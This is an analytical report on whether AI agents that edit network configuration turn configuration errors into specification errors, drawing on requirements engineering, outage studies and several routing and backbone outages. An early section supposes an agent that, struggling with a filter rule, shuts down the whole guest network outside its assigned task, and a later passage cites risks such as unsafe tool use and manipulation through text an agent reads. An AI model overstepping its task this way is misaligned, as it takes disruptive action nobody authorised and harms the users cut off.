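# Does agentic AI turn configuration errors into specification errors?

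## What configuration errors and specification errors are

Configuration is the settings, separate from the program code, that determine how software or network equipment behaves. A router, the device that forwards traffic between networks, comes with its software already written. The company that buys it supplies a configuration file, sometimes thousands of lines long, that lists the neighbouring devices, the addresses in use and the traffic to let through or drop. Cloud services have similar settings, such as memory limits, access lists and the share of users who get a new feature. A wrong setting can do as much damage as a fault in the code.

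For decades people wrote these settings by hand, or wrote scripts to generate them. AI agents, language models that plan several steps and use tools to read or change live systems, now do part of this work from instructions in ordinary language. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from assistants that only retrieve information, through agents that draft configuration changes, to controllers that continuously submit changes and check the results. When an operator writes instructions instead of settings, the errors that used to occur in the settings may disappear, or they may occur in the instructions. To tell which has happened, we need to know what counts as an error in each.

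### From intention to result

Suppose that an operator runs an office network and wants to keep the guest wireless network away from the payroll server. That wish is the intention. The operator writes it down, perhaps as a ticket: "Block guest access to the payroll server." A statement of what a change must achieve, and what it must leave alone, is a specification, whether it takes the form of a formal rule, a ticket or a sentence to an agent. A colleague, a script or an agent then turns the specification into configuration. On a common make of router the decisive line might look like this:

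`deny ip 10.20.0.0 0.0.255.255 host 10.1.5.40`

The line makes the router drop all traffic to the machine at 10.1.5.40 from the guest network, whose addresses all begin with 10.20. When the router loads the line, the running system changes. The operator then checks the result, for example by trying to open the payroll page from a guest laptop.

Even the last two steps can go wrong. In *Understanding BGP Misconfiguration*, Mahajan, Wetherall and Anderson (2002) surveyed internet router operators by email. Some had changed the configuration correctly but had not run the separate command that saved it to permanent storage, so the router went back to its old settings at the next reboot. Others had no way to notice lost connections until customers complained.

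### Four kinds of failure

The simplest failure to picture is a mistyped address: 10.1.5.4 in place of 10.1.5.40. The ticket was fine, but the configuration does not do what the ticket asks, and guests can still reach payroll. This is a configuration error. (A correct line in the wrong place, below another that already admits guest traffic, would have the same effect.)

In a specification error, the settings correctly implement the statement of what is wanted, but that statement is wrong. Suppose a ticket reads "Block guest access to the payroll server on port 443." A port is a number that separates the services on one machine, and 443 is the usual one for secure web pages. The router blocks guests from port 443, as requested. But the server also accepts remote logins on port 22, which nobody considered, so a guest can still try passwords there. A reviewer who compares the configuration with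 the ticket will find nothing wrong.

Now suppose the ticket covers every port and the address in the new line matches the company's records, but the records are outdated because a colleague moved the payroll server to 10.1.7.12 last month. The change would have worked in the system the operator had in mind, so the problem is a false belief about the system. Scripts and agents can fail the same way, since either may rely on an outdated inventory.

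The remaining failure, overreach, requires an actor with some latitude. An agent overreaches when it takes an action outside the task or authority that the operator gave it, whether or not its permissions allow the action. For example, an agent receives the ticket, has trouble with the filter rule, and shuts down the guest network altogether. Guests can no longer reach payroll, but they can't reach anything else either. The agent's account may well have had permission to disable the network, but nobody had asked the agent to do so.

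### The relation in symbols

Write *I* for the intention, *S* for the specification, *C* for the configuration and *E* for the environment in which the configuration runs, meaning the other devices, the addresses, the users and their habits. Two things should hold:

*C*, *E* ⊨ *S*

*S* captures *I*

The first line means that the configuration, running in the real environment, satisfies the specification. The second means that the operator would accept every outcome that meets the specification.

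*E*′ is the environment as imagined by whoever wrote the change. The mistyped address fails even in *E*′. With the server that has moved, *C* satisfies *S* in *E*′ but not in *E*. With the forgotten port, the first relation holds but the second doesn't. Overreach doesn't fit the scheme as well, because both relations concern outcomes and overreach concerns authority. An agent that borrowed an administrator's password to install the right rule would be overreaching even though the outcome was fine. The shutdown of the guest network was overreach, but it also exposed a gap in the ticket, which didn't say that guests should keep their internet access. One event can therefore be both overreach and a specification error.

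This scheme adapts an older one from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that deals with what a system is for. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out the framework in *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997). In Zave's own summary, the paper explains the precise nature of requirements, specifications and domain knowledge (facts about the world in which a system will run) and the relationships among them. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the central relation as

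*E*, *S* ⊢ *R*

where *R* is the requirement, a condition that the customer wants to be true in the world. His *S* is narrower than an office ticket. It describes only what the machine does at its interface with the world, in terms of signals that the machine can receive or send. His *E* is a set of assertions about the world that should hold however the machine behaves. The sign ⊢ means that one can deduce *R* from *E* and *S* with no further knowledge of the environment.

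The zoo turnstile example in Jackson and Zave's *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (1995) shows why the middle term is needed. The customer requires that nobody enter without paying. The controlling computer receives a signal when a coin drops and when a visitor pushes the barrier, but not when the visitor enters, so it cannot enforce the requirement directly. It can, however, lock the barrier. Because of how turnstiles work, a visitor cannot enter without pushing the barrier first, and cannot push it while it is locked. Given those facts, a rule about coins, pushes and locks is enough to guarantee that nobody enters without paying.

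The router is in much the same position as that computer. It can inspect addresses and port numbers, but it cannot detect which machine holds the payroll. The line in its configuration protects payroll only if the server is at 10.1.5.40, every guest device has an address in the guest range, and no other path leads around the router. Operators seldom write such assumptions down. Jackson points out that if we fail to predict how the environment will change, some of the assertions will eventually be false, and office networks change all the time. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach their students to consider how likely each assumption is to fail and how serious the failure would be, then decide whether the system should guard against it. For the payroll server, that might mean a rule that looks up the server's current address instead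 of relying on a stored one.

### Verification and validation

In engineering, verification tests whether the configuration satisfies the specification, and validation tests whether the specification captures the intention. In 1984, Barry Boehm expressed the difference as two questions, which GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats: "am I building the product right?" for verification, and "am I building the right product?" for validation.

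Easterbrook's *What are requirements?* (2004) divides verification and validation into two checks each. Verification checks that the program satisfies its specification, and that the specification would satisfy the stated requirements if the stated assumptions about the world held. Validation checks whether the engineers have found and understood all the relevant requirements, and all the relevant facts about the world. Easterbrook argues that checking the program against its specification is entirely objective, provided that the specification is precise enough and the engineers know all the properties of the program and the computer it runs on, and that a machine could conceivably do it.

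That automated check can miss a false belief about the system. If the company's address records are wrong and the new line contains the same error, a tool that compares the two will approve the line. The tool would have to query the live network to find the problem. Easterbrook gives the example of a password system that works in an office, where staff keep their passwords to themselves. The same system fails in a care home, even though it still meets its specification, because residents share their passwords when they cannot remember them.

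### Slips, mistakes and internet routing

In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason (2008) makes a related distinction about human error in general. He separates slips and lapses, in which the actions do not go as planned, from mistakes, in which they do but the plan is inadequate. A physician who means to write 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 has made a slip. A junior doctor who gives the standard dose to a patient with kidney disease, not knowing that such patients need less, has made a mistake.

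Reason classifies slips and mistakes by what happened in a person's head, whereas configuration errors and specification errors are identified by comparing the configuration with the specification, and the specification with what someone wanted. The two distinctions line up in the guest network example, where the mistyped address is a slip and a configuration error, and the forgotten port is a mistake and a specification error, but they don't always. An operator who misunderstands the router's command language will faithfully carry out a bad plan, which is a mistake, and produce a configuration error. If an operator knows about both ports but absent-mindedly leaves one out of the ticket, the slip produces a specification error.

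Reason writes, in a passage that the Flight Safety Foundation reprints, that mistakes are much harder to detect than slips because people can disagree about what the ideal plan would have been. He also writes that mistakes may go unnoticed for long periods. If agents leave operators with fewer typing errors but the same number of bad plans, the remaining errors will be harder to find on average.

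Mahajan and colleagues tried to compare how often the two kinds occur in practice by studying the internet's Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, which engineers call autonomous systems. These networks use BGP to exchange what the protocol's standard, Rekhter's *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)* (2006), calls network reachability information. A network announces a prefix to its neighbours. A prefix is a block of addresses, such as the 256 addresses in 192.0.2.0/24. Each network that passes the announcement on adds its own number at the front. A router that receives the path 500, 100, 200 can send traffic for that block to network 500, from which it travels through 100 to 200.

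Which routes a network may pass to a neighbour depends on their commercial relationship. A network passes all its routes to its customers, who pay it to carry their traffic. It passes only its own routes and those of its customers to its providers and to its peers, with which it exchanges traffic on equal terms. A network that breaks this rule by passing one provider's routes to another causes a route leak and ends up carrying traffic between the two. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, defines a route leak in *Problem Definition and Classification of BGP Route Leaks* as the spread of announcements "beyond their intended scope".

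Mahajan and colleagues could not tell from the routing data alone whether an operator had intended to announce a route, and the public registries of routing information were inaccurate or outdated. So they looked for suspicious changes over three weeks around New Year 2002, mainly new routes that disappeared within a day, and wrote to the operators. They got useful replies about 29% of the 3,748 incidents in which a network briefly announced a new route of its own. Operators confirmed that 86% of the incidents with useful replies were misconfigurations. The rest were largely equipment failures, tests and migrations to new arrangements, which had looked much the same from outside.

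Mahajan and colleagues had expected mostly slips, but found slips and mistakes about equally responsible. The balance depends on whether one counts incidents or affected prefixes. Summed across their categories, mistakes account for 54% of the confirmed incidents and slips for 26%, but slips account for 51% of the affected prefixes and mistakes for 37%, with the remainder unclassified or miscellaneous. The researchers also counted doubtful cases as slips. In the most common type of incident, at 46%, operators announced routes expecting their provider to filter them out, and were surprised to learn that the wider internet had seen them. The researchers classify this as a mistake. It is also a false belief about the system, and more careful typing would not have prevented the incidents.

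### Whose document counts as the specification

So far the ticket has been the specification and the router's file the configuration. But a configuration file is itself an instruction to a machine. To the engineer who wrote the router's software, the file is the specification that the software must carry out. The router with the mistyped address did exactly what its file specified, so to that engineer the typing error was a specification error.

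Requirements engineers know this problem well. Easterbrook notes that the old rule of thumb, that requirements state what a system does and designs state how, breaks down because the what and the how change with the level of analysis. Jackson and Zave give the example of a turnstile at a zoo. The requirement could be about controlling the turnstile, admitting visitors, or the zoo's profits, and if it is about profits, the developers might recommend selling the land. Jackson and Zave propose fixing the subject in advance by listing the events in the world that the requirement refers to.

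With agents, too, the specification should be defined as the statement that the operator gives to the person or agent preparing the change, and the configuration as what the equipment loads. An agent that writes 10.1.5.4 instead of 10.1.5.40 has then made a configuration error, just as a technician would have. If the specification were instead whatever the human wrote last, every human error would become a specification error once an agent took over the settings, and the claim that agents turn one kind of error into the other would be true by definition. Under the first definition, evidence is needed to determine how often each kind of error occurs.

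### Three candidate answers

Agents might remove configuration errors rather than turn them into specification errors. An agent can look up the server's current address, write the rule in the router's own command language and test it, without the boredom that leads people to make mistakes. If it does this reliably, fewer changes fail and no other kind of failure becomes more common.

Another possibility is that failures that used to start in the settings would start in the instruction instead. The configuration would follow the instruction more faithfully, but the instruction would be as incomplete as before, or more so, because a technician who knew the building would have asked about port 22, while the agent goes ahead without asking.

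Agents may also add failures of their own. Bilal and colleagues list incorrect diagnoses, outdated evidence, unsafe tool use, manipulation through the text an agent reads, and unrestrained execution. They also warn that unclear manuals and imprecise objectives can lead to changes that affect whether a service stays up, because one system now interprets the instruction and carries it out. In their survey, they find the evidence comparatively strong for agents that read and diagnose, and much less complete for agents that change configuration.

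These answers can all be partly true, and percentages alone cannot distinguish between them. Suppose a team has 100 failed changes a year, of which 60 are configuration errors and 20 are specification errors. If agents eliminate 50 of the configuration errors and change nothing else, specification errors rise from 20% to 40% of failures, even though there are still only 20 of them. Showing that configuration errors had become specification errors would require evidence of either more specification errors for the same number of changes or old configuration errors reappearing as gaps in the instructions.

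## What outage studies found about misconfiguration

Researchers spent some thirty years counting the causes of computer failures before AI agents began editing router configurations. Their counts show how many misconfigurations were typing errors, which agents could remove, and how many correctly implemented a bad plan. If most were the second kind, specification errors were common long before operators began giving instructions to language models.

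The published figures on misconfiguration are hard to compare. Misconfiguration makes up a tenth of the causes in one study of cloud outages and more than a quarter of the support cases at a storage company. Much of the gap comes from differences in how people counted.

### Thirty years of counts

In *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?* (2003), Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson examined whether large websites failed for the same reasons as older machines. They compared their findings with Jim Gray's work on Tandem's fault-tolerant computers. In 1986 Gray had attributed 42% of failures to operators, the people who run the machines, and 25% to software. Three years later he attributed 15% to operators and 55% to software.

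The three anonymous websites were an internet portal, a content-hosting service and a service whose users mostly read data. Two of them gave the researchers access to their problem-tracking databases, which contained 501 failures of individual components such as disks and programs. The third supplied its reports on major failures. In total, the researchers examined 138 service failures, defined as failures that could keep users out or noticeably degrade the service. They counted operators as a component of the system and attributed each service failure to the first component that failed.

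Operator error was the leading cause of failure at two of the three services, with percentages close to Gray's from 1986. At every service, configuration errors made up more than half of the operator errors that led to service failures, and at one service they made up nearly all of them. Most happened during ordinary maintenance, while operators were adding hardware or upgrading software. At the third service, network problems caused 76% of failures. Its staff made fewer day-to-day changes, so they had fewer chances to make errors.

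Yin, Ma and colleagues (2011), in *An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems*, analysed 546 real misconfigurations rather than a sample of outages. Depending on the system, 70.0% to 85.5% were mistakes in setting a parameter, a single named value such as a memory limit. Because the sample contained only misconfigurations, it can't show what share of failures they cause. *An HCI View of Configuration Problems* (2016) reports that misconfigurations accounted for 27% of technical support cases at a major American storage company. It also cites a study of Hadoop, a system for processing data on many machines, in which misconfiguration was the dominant cause of failure.

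*Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) had the broadest sample, drawn from public sources. It covered 32 popular services, including Gmail, Netflix and Amazon's cloud. For every month from January 2009 to December 2015, the researchers searched the web for each service's name, the word "outage" and the date, and read the first 30 results. They found 597 unplanned outages and tagged each with one or more of 13 causes, or with "unknown". Upgrades were the most common known cause at 16%, ahead of network failures and software bugs at 15% each. Configuration was fourth at 10%, and human error accounted for 4%.

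*Evolve or Die* (Govindan, Minei and colleagues, 2016) used much better records, though from a single company. Google's engineers analysed more than 100 internal reports on high-impact failures in the company's networks over two years. Four-fifths of the failures lasted between 10 and 100 minutes, while Google's target for its most important traffic was no more than a few minutes of downtime a month. During most of the failures, a management operation, such as an upgrade, was under way in the same part of the network.

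People often cite that last result as evidence that change causes outages. It is suggestive, but it needs a base rate, because Govindan and colleagues also write that on any given day Google is very likely to be upgrading some part of its network. To know how much an operation raises the risk, one would have to compare the time spent on operations near the failures with the time spent on them elsewhere.

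### Why the shares differ

#### What counts as a failure

A service with spare machines can lose a disk without any user noticing. Operator errors are much harder to hide, because operators tend to edit files that affect all or much of the service. In Oppenheimer and colleagues' data, hardware and software problems outnumbered operator errors among component failures, but operator error was the leading cause of the failures that reached users. The main problem therefore depends on whether one counts component failures or service failures. *Understanding Network Failures in Data Centers* similarly notes that low-level events in network logs do not necessarily mean that an application suffered or a service stopped.

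The contrast is sharpest in internet routing, where Mahajan and colleagues estimated that misconfiguration produced nearly three in four of the new routes that appeared each day. Only 13% of the confirmed incidents of this kind disrupted anyone's connectivity. They extrapolated to about 25 disruptive incidents a day across the internet, compared with roughly 1,000 ordinary failures in which a block of addresses briefly disappeared.

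Other studies filter their samples in ways that are easier to miss. Gunawi and colleagues could include only outages that made the news, so their sample favors large outages and popular services. In the Google sample, engineers wrote a report only the first time they saw a kind of failure. An error that operators repeated every week would therefore appear once, just like an error that happened only once.

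#### Overlapping labels

One event can easily involve configuration, human error and change, as when an operator mistypes a configuration value during an upgrade. Gunawi and colleagues therefore gave each outage as many tags as the reports supported. Of the 34 outages with a configuration tag, nine also had a human error tag and seven also had an upgrade tag.

With multiple tags, the share depends on what one divides by. The 10% for configuration is a share of all the tags for known causes, of which there were 340. Only 242 outages had a known cause, because the public reports gave no cause for the other 355. The same data give several defensible answers:

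| What one counts | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration outages among all 597 outages | 34 | 6% |
| Configuration tags among all 340 tags for known causes | 34 | 10% |
| Configuration outages among the 242 with a known cause | 34 | 14% |
| Outages involving configuration, human error or an upgrade, among the same 242 | 82 to 86 | 34% to 36% |

The last row has a range because the paper reports how often two tags occurred together, but not how often all three did. Someone could quote about 35% to argue that change is dangerous, or 6% to play down misconfiguration.

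Definitions also explain part of the apparent decline in human error, from Gray's 42% to the 4% reported by Gunawi and colleagues. They call the low figure positive in one way, compared with the much higher rates of 15 years earlier. But when a company wrote only that it had suffered "a configuration problem", they tagged the outage as configuration and not as human error, since a software bug might have corrupted the settings. That rule is sensible for reading press releases, but it must undercount human error. Gray also studied a different kind of system with different evidence, so we can't conclude from the two figures that operators became ten times more careful.

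Internal records also have problems. Oppenheimer and colleagues expected to get their results from a few database queries, but they found that operators often filled in the forms incorrectly and that the stated cause could contradict the operator's own account in the same record. They ended up reading the accounts one by one.

#### Number or downtime

Counting incidents gives a five-minute outage the same weight as a day-long one. According to Oppenheimer and colleagues, Kuhn's study of the American telephone network found human error behind more than 50% of incidents but only about 30% of customer minutes (the number of customers affected multiplied by the length of the failure). A later study by Enriquez, using data from a more recent year, put human error above 50% on both measures. So even within one industry, it isn't settled whether human error accounts for a smaller share of customer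 minutes than of incidents.

The internet studies also differ on repair time. At the three websites, operator errors often took much longer to repair than other failures. In the public cloud reports, natural disasters and power failures had the longest typical downtimes, and configuration problems ranked in the lower half. Repair times are hard to interpret because they depend partly on how urgent the staff think the problem is. For example, staff can delay fixing a broken machine if they have a hundred spares.

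#### Too few cases to see a trend

Gunawi and colleagues counted 34 configuration outages in seven years, too few to show much about whether the problem was growing. There were two in each of 2009, 2010 and 2012, 12 in 2014 and four in 2015. Depending on which two years are compared, these counts could support almost any claim about automation or cloud growth. Anyone measuring the effect of agents from public outage reports would face the same difficulty, and would also need companies to disclose when an agent made the change.

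In 2003, Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that internet services should collect and publish failure data in a standard format, as aviation does. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) made a similar complaint that the United States has public bodies that evaluate the reliability of cars, but cloud services have no standard evaluation.

Answering the question about agents requires knowing the share of attempted changes that fail, broken down by type of error. Mahajan and colleagues' figure of three in four new routes is fairly close to a failure rate, but it counts blocks of addresses instead of decisions. A single slip could announce close to 1,000 blocks, while a deliberate new route might involve one. The share of operators' decisions that went wrong was therefore probably far lower than three in four.

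### How much was already specification error

None of these researchers sorted their cases by whether the settings matched the ticket and whether the ticket matched what the operator wanted. Two of the studies used categories that can serve as proxies. Mahajan and colleagues separated slips from mistakes, and Yin and colleagues separated settings that break a format or rule from settings that the software accepts.

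#### Slips and mistakes in routing

The slip and mistake figures in the previous section covered networks that announced new routes of their own. Mahajan and colleagues also confirmed 211 route leaks, of which slips caused 41% and mistakes 30%. Slips also caused 75% of the 1,290 affected paths, partly because eight incidents with faulty filters produced 445 of them.

Put the two groups together and there are 1,156 confirmed misconfigurations, about half of them mistakes. It would be easy to conclude that half of all misconfigurations were specification errors. The individual causes don't support that:

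| What happened | Incidents | Share | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators expected their provider to filter out a route | 431 | 37% | False belief about the system |
| Slips, such as typing errors and forgotten filters | 332 | 29% | Mostly configuration error |
| Cause unclassified | 206 | 18% | Unknown |
| Router leaked routes during a restart or a filter update | 52 | 4% | Software bug or faulty script |
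| Rule for passing on a customer's routes ignored the path | 46 | 4% | Possible specification error |
| Old settings came back into use | 45 | 4% | Configuration error or false belief |
| Miscellaneous | 43 | 4% | Mixed |

The published causes add up to one incident fewer than the total. The mistakes are in the first, fourth, fifth and sixth rows. In by far the largest group, operators misunderstood what their provider would do. Another group includes a bug in a major vendor's routers, which is unrelated to anyone's instructions.

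The 46 incidents in the fifth row are the best candidates for specification errors, and they show how such an error can stay hidden. Suppose network A has a customer, C, and buys internet access from two providers, P1 and P2. A's operator wants to carry C's traffic over the direct link between A and C, and writes a rule that lets A announce C's addresses to both providers. While the link works, the rule does what the operator intended. When the link fails, A receives another route to C from P1, and the rule still lets A announce C's addresses to P2. Traffic for C then flows from P2 through A to P1, so A carries traffic between its two providers without being paid for it.

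The router follows the rule correctly, but the rule omits the condition that A should announce the addresses only when its path leads directly to C. That condition mattered only after a failure. The operators corrected their filters when the researchers told them about the problem.

Even this case is arguable, because nobody recorded whether the fault was in the specification or the configuration. Mahajan and colleagues describe the policy as simple and blame the router's command language for making it hard to express. If an operator wrote "carry C's traffic over the direct link only" in a ticket and then got the filter wrong, that was a configuration error. But the specification itself was wrong if the ticket said "announce C's addresses to both providers".

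In the routing data, specification errors made up between about 4% and about 35% of confirmed misconfigurations. The upper figure counts every unclassified and miscellaneous incident as a specification error, along with the 104 slips for which operators admitted an error but gave no detail. I would not read the middle of that range as an estimate. The firmer result is that false beliefs about the system were more common than specification errors, even at the upper figure, because those involving the provider's filters alone account for 37%.

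The proportions change again among the 123 new-route incidents that disrupted connectivity, where slips caused 57% and mistakes 16%. None of the 431 cases of misplaced trust in a provider did so. In the largest group, with 54 incidents, networks announced addresses belonging to somebody else, usually because an operator had typed a similar number by mistake. For these failures, an agent that copied numbers correctly would have been an improvement. The numbers are small, though, and they exclude route leaks, whose effect on connectivity the researchers set aside for simplicity. They also cover only errors that lasted less than a day, and a typing error that breaks somebody's connection is likely to be fixed sooner than a bad policy that has not yet broken anything.

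#### Valid settings with the wrong effect

Between 38.1% and 53.7% of the parameter mistakes that Yin and colleagues examined broke a format or a rule. For example, a memory limit might be set to a word instead of a number. These are almost certainly configuration errors, since few people ask for a setting that the software cannot accept. The remaining 46% to 62% were valid settings that still caused trouble. They made up very roughly a third to a half of all the misconfigurations in the sample.

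Any specification errors among the parameter mistakes must be valid settings, but many configuration errors are valid settings too. The router would accept both the mistyped payroll address from the previous section and the rule that omitted a port. A reviewer would need the ticket to tell that the first was a configuration error and the second a specification error. Yin's split therefore implies that at most about half of the parameter mistakes were specification errors, and it sets no minimum. The split is more useful for judging automated checks, since a program that looks only at formats would miss about half of the bad parameters, whoever or whatever had written them.

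#### Wrong beliefs in the case descriptions

The written cases in the other studies include many valid settings that were based on a misunderstanding of the system. At one of the three services Oppenheimer studied, an operator configured an email server not to run a program that looked up usernames. The operator did not realise that the same server handled postings to the service's newsgroups and needed the program to check who had sent them. The server silently discarded the postings, and the service learned of the problem when users noticed that theirs were missing. In one of the cloud outages Gunawi studied, a company added servers and network capacity but kept the old load limit, which had been right for the smaller network, in a safety mechanism that protected the network.

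I think it is more useful to attribute both events to false beliefs than to specification errors, because the remedy is different. Either could be called a specification error, since a complete instruction would have mentioned newsgroups or the load limit. But someone had to look at the system to learn that the email server handled newsgroups, and thinking about what the operator wanted would not have revealed it. Govindan and colleagues make a similar distinction between false beliefs and faulty execution, with separate categories for poor assessment of an operation's risks and for operations that staff carried out incorrectly.

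The cases suggest that the three-way split matters more than the two-way one in this report's title. Slips were common, clear specification errors are hard to find in the records, and a large share of the failures came from people who knew what they wanted and wrote it down correctly but were wrong about the facts. An agent could prevent many of those failures by reading the live system before it acts, but it would reproduce them if it accepted the operator's description of the system without checking.

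### When one failure has several causes

A more basic objection to all these percentages is that large failures rarely have one cause. If an outage happened only because a wrong setting, a software bug and a backup that didn't start coincided, filing it under any one of the three misdescribes it.

Oppenheimer and colleagues had this problem with their own evidence. One of the services kept its problem-tracking database on a single disk, with a nightly copy on a second machine and a backup on tape. A configuration problem had stopped the tape backup for a year and a half, but staff considered fixing it a low priority because they still had the nightly copy. The main disk then failed, and later that evening, before anyone had noticed the failure, an operator wiped and reinstalled the machine that held the copy, so the database was lost.

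Whether this outage counts as a misconfiguration, a hardware failure or an operator error depends on which component is blamed. Under the rule that blames the first component to fail, a researcher could choose the tape backup. Gray blamed the last component in the chain, which points to the operator who wiped the second machine. The researchers wondered whether it was fair to call that an operator error when the operator didn't know the main disk had failed. They decided that it was, though an understandable one. In this report's terms, the operator acted on a false belief about the system. Wiping the second machine would have been harmless if the main disk had been working.

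Under a common definition, a root cause is anything without which the failure would not have happened. The loss of the database had at least three such causes.

At the three websites, almost all the chains of failed components had one or two links, so the choice between blaming the first component and blaming the last would seldom have changed the result. Gray's chains were longer. Only 20% had a single link, and another 20% had three or more. The recorded length also depends on what people wrote down. A missing test or a confusing manual is not a component, so it never appears in the chain.

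The public cloud data support the objection more strongly. The 34 configuration outages were also given other tags at least 48 times in total, including 13 for software bugs and 12 for excess load, so some of them must have had two or more further causes. Typically, a setting sends too many requests to one group of machines, and recovery software responds by sending even more. Gunawi and colleagues argue that such combinations are why outages persist in systems full of spare parts. For a spare to help, the system has to detect the fault and switch over correctly, and the spare has to work. They found failures of each kind among the outages.

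I think the shares are still useful if we read them as how often each cause was involved. Configuration was involved in 14% of outages with a known cause, but those outages may have had other causes too, so we can't conclude that other causes were involved in only 86%. The shares can add up to more than 100%, and in Gunawi's data they add up to about 140%.

If the wrong setting was necessary for an outage, an agent that chose the right one would have prevented it, even if the company attributed the outage to a bug. Agents could therefore prevent more outages than the share attributed to configuration suggests. But in the 13 outages that involved both a configuration problem and a bug, the bug would still be in the software, and a correct setting that nobody had tried before might also trigger it.

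## How route leaks and global pushes spread one wrong setting

Most wrong settings do little harm beyond the machine that holds them, but route leaks and global pushes can carry one much further. A route leak spreads from one network to the next. In a global push, a company's distribution system copies a setting to all its machines, often within seconds. An agent that takes over configuration work may prevent or introduce the small error that triggers a widespread outage. Whether the error's effects stay small depends on existing conditions, such as missing filters or software that crashes on unexpected input.

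### The route leak of June 2019

On 24 June 2019, traffic for Amazon, Cloudflare and many other services began flowing towards Allegheny Technologies, a Pennsylvania steel company whose network could not carry it. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects other companies' websites, lost about 15% of its global traffic at the worst point, according to Cloudflare's *How Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts of the Internet*.

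The routes came from DQE Communications, a small internet provider that used a BGP optimiser, a product that alters routes to steer traffic over preferred links. The optimiser split blocks of addresses that other networks had announced. For example, it split Cloudflare's block 104.20.0.0/20, which contains 4,096 addresses, into two halves of 2,048, 104.20.0.0/21 and 104.20.8.0/21, so that DQE could send traffic for each half over a different link. (The number after the slash is the number of leading bits that all addresses in the block share, so a larger number means a smaller block.) This did no harm as long as the new routes stayed inside DQE's network.

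DQE announced its routes to Allegheny, a customer that also bought internet access from Verizon. Allegheny leaked the routes to Verizon, which then announced them to the rest of the internet.

Other networks preferred these routes because a router always uses the most specific block that contains the destination. The address 104.20.9.1 lies in both Cloudflare's /20 and the second /21, so traffic for it follows the /21. Routers consider path length and the commercial relationship between networks only when choosing between routes to the same block. Cloudflare did not announce the /21s itself, so neither factor could make a router choose Cloudflare's route over a leaked one. *The deep-dive into how Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts* (Levy, 2019) uses public archives of routing data to show that the leak disrupted Telecom Italia's traffic even though that network had a direct connection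 to Cloudflare.

Those archives put the leak of Cloudflare's routes between 10:34 and 12:39 UTC. An observer at the time counted about 2,400 affected networks. A typical leaked route had this path:

`701, 396531, 33154, 3356, 13335`

From right to left, the numbers stand for Cloudflare, its provider Level 3, DQE, Allegheny and Verizon. The path still ends with Cloudflare's number, so a check of the route's origin alone would have accepted it.

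Filters at almost every step could have stopped the leak. DQE could have attached the standard NO_EXPORT tag, which tells routers not to announce a route outside their own network. Allegheny could have announced only its own addresses; Levy found just one block registered to it. Verizon could have capped the number of routes it accepted from Allegheny. It could also have checked them against the public registry, where the list of networks that DQE and its customers were expected to announce did not include Cloudflare. Cloudflare had also stated in a signed record that nobody should accept routes for pieces of its /20 blocks, and checking routes against that record would have caught the halves whatever path they took.

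Verizon applied none of these filters to Allegheny. BGP routers generally accept what a neighbour announces unless an operator has configured them not to. Most of the large networks that exchange traffic with Verizon accepted the routes it passed on, but AT&T, NTT and Telia did not. These three companies, like Verizon and Level 3, belong to the small group of "tier 1" networks, which all connect directly to one another. Any tier 1 network can reach Level 3 without Verizon's help, so if Verizon offers a route that passes through Level 3, something must be wrong, and the three companies reject such routes automatically.

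Cloudflare put Verizon's missing filters down to "sloppiness or laziness". Cloudflare was an injured party, however, and had been promoting signed route records. On the NANOG mailing list (2019), where network operators discuss such events, one contributor agreed that Verizon was at fault but wanted a harder line on the optimiser and the steel company too. (In January 2026 Cloudflare had to report a route leak of its own, from a misconfigured router.)

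Cloudflare could not stop the 2019 leak on its own. Its engineers emailed and phoned DQE and Verizon early in the American morning and eventually reached someone at DQE who could fix the problem. They stayed on the line while DQE withdrew the routes. Verizon still had not replied more than eight hours after the incident.

### When the repair tools fail too

A global push has no neighbours that might refuse the change. If a company's own checks pass it, every machine receives it.

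Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for more than seven hours on 4 October 2021, according to the network monitoring company ThousandEyes. That night Facebook blamed "configuration changes on the backbone routers", in a statement reprinted by Krebs on Security (2021). The backbone is the private network that joins Facebook's data centres. The next day Facebook (2021) explained that, during routine maintenance, a command intended to assess the backbone's available capacity had disconnected all of it. A tool that audited such commands should have blocked this one, but a bug in the tool prevented it from doing so.

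A second failure followed automatically. Smaller Facebook sites, closer to users, run the DNS servers that translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. These servers use BGP to announce how to reach them, and they withdraw the announcement if they lose contact with the data centres. This works well when one site has a broken link, because users can go to another. On 4 October every site lost contact at once and withdrew its announcement, so nobody could reach the DNS servers even though they were still working.

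The engineers had also lost most of their means of repair. Normal remote access was down, and so was the separate "out-of-band" network for emergencies. Many of the internal tools for investigating outages had stopped working without DNS. Staff were also locked out of their offices, DatacenterDynamics reported. Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, but security measures delayed them further, because the buildings are hard to enter and the routers are hard to modify even with physical access. Facebook still thinks the added security is worth a slower recovery from outages like this, which should be rare.

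Once the backbone was back, the engineers could not turn everything on at once. Power use had fallen by tens of megawatts at individual data centres, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. The company had practised this kind of recovery in drills that regularly take whole data centres offline, but it had never simulated the loss of the entire backbone.

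Nine months later the Canadian operator Rogers lost its network in a similar way. The outage lasted about 26 hours, affected more than 12 million customers and left many of them unable to make emergency calls. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for the Canadian telecommunications regulator, is more detailed than most companies' accounts of their own outages, though many technical passages are blacked out in the published version.

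Rogers was in the sixth of seven phases of an upgrade to its core network, which carried both mobile and fixed-line traffic. At 4:43 a.m. on 8 July 2022, staff deleted a filter from a router that fed the core while tidying up the configuration. The filter had limited which internet routes the router copied into Rogers's internal routing protocol. Without it, the router copied them all. By 4:58 the routes had exceeded the memory of every core router, and the core routers stopped processing traffic. A limit on the number of routes a core router would accept would have prevented the crash, but Rogers had not set one.

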